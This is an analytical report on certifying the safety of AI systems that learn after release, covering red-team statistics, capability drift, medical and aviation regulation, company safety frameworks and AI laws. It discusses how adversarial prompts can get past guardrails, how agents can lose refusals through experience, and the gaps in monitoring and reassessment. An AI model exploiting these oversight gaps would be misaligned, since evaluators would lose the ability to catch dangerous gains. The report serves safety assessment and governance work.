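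Rare harms are much harder to exclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a hypothesised rate of harm with a rate half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

All of these rates also depend on the prompts. A clean result from a fixed set is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could obtain. The harder testers try to elicit harm, the more informative their failure is. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. According to Kaur, one failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages, which may change with each version of a learning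 system.

Limits on the updates themselves might avoid the need to test every state. If each update could raise c by at most b, then after H updates

c(z_H) ≤ c(z₀) + Hb

With 20 points between the original capability and the threshold, 1,752 updates would be safe if b were below about 0.011 points. Such a limit seems impossible to prove for a retrained language model, especially if small differences in early experience can grow. The assessor would also need an upper bound on c(z₀).

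*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying agent keeps its general ability to learn from data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models it can turn itself into. Capacity is the range of patterns a family of models can fit. The paper recommends combining a test for improvement with a cap on capacity. Such a cap would not prevent an agent from learning dangerous abilities, because a network with a fixed number of weights can learn to hack without any increase in capacity.

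In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) freezes the main model and allows changes only to the scaffold and a small add-on to the model. Sengupta notes that the gates can only select among behaviours the frozen model can already produce. If so, a thorough enough assessment of that model would cover everything the agent could later do, but it would again depend on how well the testers could elicit those behaviours.

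Cai and colleagues derive a "performance ceiling", the level above which their main gate can no longer confirm improvements. If every task is pass or fail, the tolerated change on tasks the agent already solves is 5 points, and the measurement error is 3 points, the ceiling is (1 − 0.03) / (1 + 0.05), or about 92%. The term can mislead, because the agent might still be able to do better. Cai and colleagues describe another gate that can confirm some improvements above this level.

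### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests and answers. The proof is not about systems that keep learning, although it might seem to support the view that no lasting safety certificate is possible.

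Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could prove it for one of them, a program could search through all possible proofs and print the first such prompt it found. Besides a fixed amount of code, that program needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits for a million). When n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the proved statement. So for such n, the checker can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

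Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any guardrails. This conclusion seems to need a further argument, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that rejected every prompt would stop every attack, although it would be useless. The conclusion is still plausible for useful systems, because there are so many ways to disguise a request and attackers keep finding new ones. Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but far too large to test in full.

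NIST recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even if the theorem doesn't fully support it.

The theorem includes no update rule, experience or measure of capability over time, so it doesn't show that capability drift is unbounded or that a certificate for a learning process is impossible. It is relevant to p(attempt), the other half of the earlier formula for harm, because an assessor can't assume that guardrails will reduce this probability to zero. It doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, so the assessor would still have to measure that.

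## How medicine and aviation approve products that learn

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have so far chosen to approve fixed versions of products rather than products that go on learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer release new versions of a device without a new application if the agency and the manufacturer have agreed on the changes and the tests in advance, but it does not seem to have authorised any device that learns continuously in use. Aviation regulators have a name for systems that learn in use but no settled method for approving them.

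### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones in a framework it proposed in 2019. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might produce a different answer a month later. A locked algorithm is close to a frozen system, although a frozen chatbot would not quite meet the definition because its answers to the same input vary.

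The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to apply again. If its software could improve every few months, the manufacturer must either apply repeatedly or let the product become outdated.

The FDA's 2019 proposal introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes changes before making them. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

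### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three elements: a description of modifications, which lists the planned changes; a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them; and an impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* points out that the protocol should include acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, so the manufacturer can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

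The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any listed change without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device remains safe and effective. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the FDA's approach is the most developed example outside the EU to draw on for the EU's rule on changes that a provider defines in advance.

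A plan therefore resembles an update gate that the regulator has approved. But people carry out each update, and the result is normally another locked product.

### One device, from version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, reads chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient probably has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Without it, doctors may need a surgical biopsy when scans are inconclusive, and some patients do not survive the procedure. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* limits doctors to using the output as supplementary information when referring patients.

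The FDA authorised version 1 of Fibresolve in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then made version 2 under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but an FDA record (2025) shows that the agency authorised a plan for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" in November 2025, under a separate application. It is unclear whether these are the same plan.

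| Element of the plan | Fibresolve's update |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Add a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan, and combine its output with version 1's |
| Validation | Detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and clear more than 80% of those without it, with neither figure more than 10 points below version 1's |
| Impact assessment | No separate account published, but the software falls back on version 1 when the extra data are missing |

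Imvaria trained version 2 on the same patients as version 1. It then tested both versions on 300 other patients, nearly all of whom had a final diagnosis supported by surgical tissue. Version 1 detected the disease in 34 of the 83 patients who had it (41.0%), and version 2 detected it in 37 (44.6%). Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191.

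The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients. From the totals, version 2 must have been right about 8 of them and version 1 about 2. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak. (Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report p = 1.00, apparently because their test compares how many scans each version flagged, which was 63 both times.)

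However, the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not much worse. The 95% interval for the change in the detection rate ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points. Version 2 passed because the lower end was well above the limit of −10.

This margin is wide. If version 2 had detected three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from about −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have passed the comparison. It would probably have failed the 30% minimum, because 31 patients out of 83 is not reliably above 30% in so small a group (p ≈ 0.09). Because the minimum is the same for every version, it also limits bio-creep, the build-up of small permitted losses.

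Comparing each version with version 1 would also limit bio-creep. However, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues refer in some places to the originally authorised version and in others to the prior one, and these differ from version 3 onward.

The result has other limits. Imvaria's own staff took part in the study, and the company tested version 2 on the same patients it had used to validate version 1. The more versions a company tests on the same 300 people, the more its choices fit those people in particular. Version 2 was also no better than version 1 at finding early disease. Both versions detected 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

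### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (Eglovitch, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are unidentified barriers to using the plans.

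*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports a later count, through April 2026, of 170 devices with plans, including 34 AI devices in radiology. The 170 also include devices without AI, so that total is not comparable with a count of AI devices alone. Use of the plans is growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices in 2025 alone, but the 34 make up only about 4% of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list.

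Outsiders often can't tell what a plan allows. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about an update, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Dabek and colleagues found all the elements they looked for in 72% of cases. In the radiology review, the summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's own summary.

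None of these counts sorts devices by whether they keep learning, so the evidence on continuous learning is indirect. In radiology, most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or better algorithms. No public summary mentioned continuous monitoring of performance or a set level of decline that would trigger retraining. A device that learned continuously would need at least continuous monitoring, and its summary would probably mention it.

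Ordinary retraining is rare as well. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

The FDA has no track record with generative AI either. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list, and none of them uses a large language model. The closest case is RecovryAI's app for patients, which received "breakthrough" status in March 2026, though that status does not allow the company to sell it.

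### Proposals in Britain

British regulators may move further away from one-time approval. In September 2026, a commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended that hospitals first use a new AI model under close supervision and within tight limits, and that the MHRA grant fuller authorisation once the model has proved safe in practice. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this approach to the L-plates that learner drivers display. The commission also recommended monitoring throughout a device's working life, safety information that the public can search, and stronger enforcement powers.

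The commission, quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, says that as devices become more adaptive, it will be "more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before they go on sale. It therefore asks the MHRA for a way to authorise changes in advance, much as the FDA does, and for more regular reports on how devices perform. The government will respond to these proposals separately, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

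Monitoring can detect a mistake only after the correct answer is known. Among the patients in Fibresolve's test, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so a hospital that checked the software against final diagnoses would typically learn of a mistake about seven months late. A system retrained every five hours would go through roughly 1,000 versions in that time. Staged authorisation reduces the harm from this delay because fewer patients depend on the product while its record is short.

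### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a distinction similar to the FDA's. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024) uses "learned" for AI that is static once in operation and "learning" for AI that continues to adapt.

Designers of learned AI can show that it is safe before anyone flies with it. They may use recorded flight data to train an improved version, but every new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often they can update. Cursor nearly reverses these priorities, since its tests have to fit within the five-hour update cycle.

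Even learned AI is hard to fit into the usual methods, because aircraft engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. The FAA still expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require proof that a system does its job and that its failures are tolerable, whatever technology it uses. The agency wants engineers to gain experience in lower-risk settings first, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

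The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. It sees two possible approaches: building safeguards into the environment where the system operates, or making safety checks part of the learning process. It treats both as research topics and suggests that new regulations may be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

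In 2023, researchers tried the second approach on a system being developed for the US Navy to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and assault ships. Several image classifiers ran side by side, and a manager program recorded their confidence and chose the best answer. Separate components predicted when performance might fall below the required minimum, checked results against the requirements, and retrained the classifiers. In simulations, the framework could detect unfamiliar data and tell when the system was no longer performing safely. These results are encouraging for image recognition, but simulated tests with a fixed set of requirements are far from certification.

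The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI, which seem aimed at models that designers train before use. Its first formal proposal, in November 2025, concerned AI that assists people or works alongside them, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports. According to Aviacion al Dia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

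EASA's draft concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily keep learning in flight, and EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention learning during operation.

### What transfers to general-purpose assistants

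Fibresolve has one job, so its maker could describe a planned change completely. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't list in advance which abilities will change, because the notes that help an agent repair one company's servers might also help it break into another's. The developer could instead list the ways an agent is allowed to change, such as letting it write notes but not alter its own permissions. This would block some dangerous updates, but it would not have prevented the loss of refusals that Zhao and colleagues measured, since their agents learned only from harmless tasks.

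Fibresolve's testers could also compare its answers with a diagnosis that surgical tissue usually supported. Tests for dangerous abilities have no comparable reference answer because of the elicitation gap.

Medical and aviation tests are designed mainly to stop performance from falling. A safety assessor would need to reverse Fibresolve's comparison to check whether an ability had risen too far. Suppose the 83 patients were 83 hacking tasks, and the rules allowed a rise of at most 5 points since release. The measured rise of 3.6 points is within the limit, but the interval extends to +9.1, so the system would fail. To bring the upper end below 5 with the same measured rise, testers would need about 1,300 tasks. A diagnostic tool can pass with so few patients partly because its test doesn't need to rule out a large improvement.

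The number of versions is another obstacle. Fibresolve's version 1 dates from 2024, and a comparison with version 2 was published in July 2026. Cursor could release several versions in a day, and an assistant with its own memory for each user has at least as many states as users. The FAA concluded that nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, which applies to both Cursor and the assistant.

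Some of the regulators' practices would still work. A developer can fix its tests and pass marks before it sees an update, keep the test data away from the system, and compare every version with the one it originally assessed. It can also keep that original version ready as a fallback, as Imvaria does, if it is willing to give up later improvements. The FAA's rule that the pace of updates depends on the time needed to test them would also work, though it would probably end five-hour update cycles for any system that needed a serious assessment of dangerous abilities.

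Few medical manufacturers have asked for a change control plan, even though having one spares them a new application for each listed change. An AI developer that can already update its assistant without asking anyone has less to gain from a similar plan, so AI developers may not adopt one by choice.

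## What AI companies' safety frameworks say about learning after release

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply when they find them, and when they will test again. The timing of these later tests matters for systems that learn after release, because a developer that tests only new releases could leave a changing system untested for a long time.

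Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all plan to reassess their models after certain kinds of change, but none clearly promises to reassess a system that has become more capable through its own learning. Their frameworks are often worded broadly enough to cover such a gain once someone at the company notices it, though the companies make few commitments to look for one.

### The frameworks and their triggers

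METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from before the 2026 revisions, lists twelve companies with published policies. The list includes xAI, the original developer of Grok, but no Chinese companies. It also omits Cursor, the clearest case of a company retraining a model on live use. Most frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

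The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Framework | What prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval | What testers assess | Memory or online training named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model | A report every 3 to 6 months | Models | No |
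| OpenAI, Preparedness | Significant new features or other changed conditions, or updates with unexpectedly large gains | None | Models and agentic systems | Not in its testing rules |
| OpenAI, Governance | A material change in capabilities, riskier integrations or a serious incident | A decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | Models | No |
| Google DeepMind | A new version whose gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks | None | Models, with added scaffolds | Not in its assessment rules |
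| Meta | Significant changes, including new tools and scaffolds, or changed circumstances | None | Models as part of a system | Not in its assessment rules |

### Checks that follow the calendar

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced a Risk Report, due every three to six months, that covers all the company's publicly deployed models. A fixed schedule gives some protection against drift because the report is due even if nobody has noticed a change.

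Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. This promise would not cover a system that improved after deployment, since Anthropic would not be deploying a new model. It also doesn't clearly cover a new memory feature, such as dreaming, that Anthropic adds to an existing model.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must include capability tests and their results for every model it covers, but Anthropic does not promise to rerun the tests for each report. Old results may be good enough for a model that does not learn after release. For an agent that has kept notes for six months, they describe what it could do before it had any notes. Anthropic defines its danger thresholds by what "AI systems" can do, so results for the model without its notes might not show whether the agent has crossed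 one.

A report can also be out of date when it is published. Under version 3.4, in force since July, it describes the situation on a date up to 30 days earlier. A system change made just after that date might not appear until the next report, up to seven months later. In December, the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest, and none of the policy changes recorded since February concerns memory or online training.

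Anthropic's earlier trigger for testing was closer to the idea of drift. From October 2024, the company planned a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both would give a fourfold increase. Under the second condition, many small improvements could together require new tests, even if none was large enough on its own. However, it was unclear whether an agent's own notes would count as an enhancement. The new schedule avoids this question, but it guarantees a report rather than a full assessment.

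The interval between rounds of tests was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round three days late, that the delay improved its elicitation, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If three months was too short for a thorough assessment, no developer could thoroughly assess every version of a model that changes several times a day.

The six-month check in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less demanding. At each check, OpenAI will decide whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the model is still similarly safe, or OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The exception for upcoming releases could matter for systems that learn, because customers may keep using the old model, with everything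 in its memory, after the new one arrives.

How useful this check is also depends on what OpenAI tests. If OpenAI retested the model without an agent's notes, it would miss any gain from those notes, as in the earlier coding agent example.

### Checks that follow a change

The frameworks are best suited to cases when a developer first adds memory to a released model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "significant new features" that make an existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. Meta plans to write a new report when added tools, scaffolds or workflows materially increase a released model's capabilities in dangerous areas. Either rule could lead to tests when a memory feature launches, but the memory would be nearly empty then.

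These rules are harder to apply to what the system learns over the following months, because the developer adds no further feature. Skills learned over a year could still trigger either of two more general clauses. OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". Meta will update its report after any change in circumstances that materially alters its earlier assessment.

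Both clauses depend on what the company already knows. A developer that never tests the changed system may have no grounds to believe that its capabilities have changed, and so no duty to test it. OpenAI also says it may run lighter evaluations when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed, which raises the same problem. Monitoring after release could provide the missing evidence, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it in their risk assessments. However, monitoring users is a poor way to discover a new dangerous ability, because it works only after somebody has tried to use the ability and the monitors have recognised the attempt.

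Google DeepMind's rules suit retrained weights better. The company assesses various checkpoints at the end of post-training runs to see whether their capabilities have materially changed. It compares each with the last checkpoint that received a full assessment, rather than with the previous version. This comparison stops small permitted changes from adding up without limit, as the mathematics of update gates shows.

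The comparison uses general benchmarks and facts about the model, such as its size and origin. Google DeepMind may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks alone could miss a narrow gain, since further training in coding has sometimes improved hacking ability and sometimes reduced it. It is also unclear when a continuous training process counts as a completed run. A developer could treat every five-hour cycle as one, or decide that the run never ends. An agent that learns only by writing notes has no training run, so this rule would not trigger a test.

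### Small gains between assessments

Meta presumes that a model keeps its existing risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning, scaffolding or tool integration, even if these changes increase its dangerous capabilities. This sensibly avoids a new report for every minor change. But Meta sets no explicit limit on how many such changes can accumulate, which creates the same risk as the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues studied in medical software.

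Another of Meta's triggers does count computing cumulatively. It applies when a significant update uses substantially more computing than the total behind the last version with a published report. This would catch a long programme of retraining but could miss an improvement in one skill that takes little computing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, for example, fine-tuning on 33 successful attempts improved a hacking agent.

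Meta's numerical threshold for hacking shows how small a gain could matter. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, counting a challenge as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds, Meta rates its risk in the two main hacking scenarios as moderate or lower. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

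1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This gives 65% when p is 10% and 80% when p is 15%. If all the challenges in a category were equally hard, notes that raised single-attempt success from 10% to 15% would therefore take a model past the limit. Meta would then provisionally rate the model as high risk and give it harder tests, but only if somebody had repeated the simple ones. Ordinary experience may not push a model past the limit, since the share of tasks that Froger and colleagues' agents solved at least once barely changed.

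Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level of capability, leaving a buffer for gains between assessments so that it has warning before a model reaches that level. Suppose the critical level is 60% on a hacking test, the alert threshold is 45%, and a model scores 44% at release. If each five-hour update added 0.01 points, as in the earlier invented example, the model would reach 60% after 1,600 updates, or about 11 months. The buffer would work if testers reassessed the model within that time. Google DeepMind can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is fast, but it sets no maximum time between assessments.

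Buffers matter more as models approach the thresholds, because a modest gain after release could change the conclusion that a model is below one. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence.

### When safeguards weaken after release

A system can also become more dangerous without gaining any new ability if experience makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. As an example of its standard for release, Meta's framework requires a model that needs extra safeguards to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test related to biological weapons. In Zhao and colleagues' web experiment, learning from harmless tasks raised the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out by about 12 percentage points. An equal drop in safe responses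 would take a model from 85% on BioTIER to 73%, below Meta's standard. The two tests are very different, so this comparison shows only that a loss of that size would be large enough to matter.

Meta will continue to monitor how well its safeguards work after deployment, and OpenAI will review its own if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing. Neither company sets a date for repeating the refusal tests. Anthropic must discuss how effective its safeguards are in every Risk Report, so it at least has a regular occasion to check whether they have weakened.

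OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to argue in a safety case that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm because it lacks, among other things, "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". Memory that lasts between sessions might be such a mechanism. If OpenAI had made this argument for a model without memory, it would need to reconsider the argument when it added memory, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

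### Testing with accumulated memory

A developer could account for later learning in its original assessment by making the test system as capable as possible. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Meta gives its agents a scaffold designed for the task and a large token budget. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune a model, Meta also trains it on the dangerous subject before testing it. Google DeepMind tries to use suitable scaffolds, computing power and "other augmentations".

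These methods probably cover much of what an agent could gain by rewriting its own scaffold, since most of that gain seems to come from abilities the model already has. They cover gains from experience less well, because turning on a memory feature for a test adds little if the memory is empty, and none of the five frameworks includes an instruction to fill it first.

OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It says this is because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving, but a safety margin set for that reason could also cover some drift. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. These could include a large store of learned skills, although the framework does not require OpenAI to list it.

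Google DeepMind comes closest to mentioning capability drift. When it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment". But it makes this assessment only for models that have already reached one of its capability levels. A model just below the lowest level would not receive one, even though later learning might raise it to that level.

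Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model and its tests, when they release the model. This is too early to report how customers' use has changed the system, unless testers build up a realistic memory beforehand. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a similar document, a safety and preparedness report on its model Muse Spark, together with the new framework. Meta requires these reports to describe the elicitation, the time and resources spent, and the access given to testers, which should let readers tell whether the tests included accumulated memory. But the frameworks don't require developers to run such a test or publish its results.

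### A gap, or general wording that already applies

One reading is that the frameworks don't need to mention memory. They use broad terms such as "material change" because developers can't predict every way a model might improve. A list of particular memory features would soon be out of date, and readers might assume that anything missing from it was exempt. OpenAI and Meta explicitly present most of their triggers as examples. On this reading, a developer that learned of a dangerous gain in capability could not excuse inaction because the gain came from a notes file.

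The silence can also be read as a gap, because broad wording takes effect only when someone makes the relevant measurement, and it doesn't ensure that anyone will. This seems the stronger reading for storage-based learning, since retesting the model alone would not reveal what customers' agents have learned. The wording is more adequate for retrained weights, because each update at least produces a new version that the developer could test. The main uncertainty is how often the developer would test these versions.

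One of Google DeepMind's thresholds avoids the problem by measuring results instead of test scores. A model reaches this threshold if people have used the model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The company can look for this in its own progress. It expects any such acceleration to come from models combined with workflows rather than from a model alone, so an agent that became a much better researcher through its notes would count. The same approach would be unacceptable for biological weapons, because the developer would learn that a system had crossed the threshold only after somebody had used it to do harm.

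## What AI laws say about learning after release

Of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning after release, and the main rules do not apply until December 2027. Colorado passed a similar rule in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The laws already in force mostly cover models rather than systems, and they largely let developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

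| Law | Status in December 2026 | What prompts a new assessment, report or notice | Learning after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A "substantial modification" | Exempt if the provider determined the changes in advance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Under a voluntary code, a material change or, for the most capable models, six months | Further training is a named example of a material change |
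| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Release of a "substantially modified" frontier model | Not named |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | Not named |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | A "material update" | The 2024 exemption is gone |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in machinery. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties.

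Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act's articles on conformity assessment and monitoring were not postponed, but they are for checking compliance with requirements that were, so they probably have little effect until those requirements apply.

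Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. A provider could therefore release a learning system in 2026 and argue for years that its design has stayed the same, whatever it has learned.

### When a change is substantial

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, although EU guidance on product rules lets the provider skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

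*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the most detailed analysis of this definition. It describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes would probably be substantial. It is less clear whether the change would be substantial if the retailer only retrained the system on the past year's applications, or if the vendor replaced the underlying model with a more accurate one.

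The definition concerns compliance rather than capability. A hiring system could learn enough about its owner's computers to break into them. If it still ranked applicants accurately under human supervision, this change might not affect any requirement the assessment checked. The provider's duty to manage foreseeable risks might cover the new ability, but the Act has no test for it comparable to the dangerous-capability tests in company frameworks.

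### The exemption for systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, along with the means of keeping the system compliant. This resembles an American change control plan for a medical device.

The word "pre-determined" can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the provider must describe each change itself. A system that learns from its users could hardly ever qualify, because nobody knows beforehand what they will teach it. On a broader reading, the provider must describe the learning process and set limits on how far performance may change. CERRE takes roughly this view, considering that learning from users' feedback can be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed the changes and they stay within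 the limits of its risk assessment. The broader reading seems better, since the narrow one would leave the exemption with almost nothing to cover.

The limits matter most when changes are small. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 20% of male applicants and 18% of equally qualified female applicants when its provider assesses it, and the documentation allows a gap of up to 4 points. If monthly retraining widens the gap by half a point each time, the fifth update takes it to 4.5 points and outside the exemption. Without a stated limit, the provider might judge each update separately and consider all of them routine. (The numbers are invented.)

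To address this problem, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would address the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied. But CERRE presents the check only as an option for regulators to weigh against its cost, and recommends that routine updates generally remain exempt. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the analysis, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

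Two other articles apply to learning systems whether or not their changes are exempt. Under Article 15(4), a provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. For example, a hiring system that learns from managers' decisions may be learning from its own earlier recommendations. Under Article 72, a provider must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that it still complies. This monitoring could reveal a loss of accuracy, but it could miss an ability that nobody had used.

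A system can also get worse because another system it relies on has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm. The first provider recalibrates its system under an approved plan, and the second system, though unchanged, becomes less reliable because the estimates now mean something slightly different. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Agents that rely on one another's outputs could have the same problem.

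### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. Providers must keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date, although some open-source models are exempt. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

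The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's life. A provider that retrains its model therefore keeps its existing duties rather than taking on a new set each time. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

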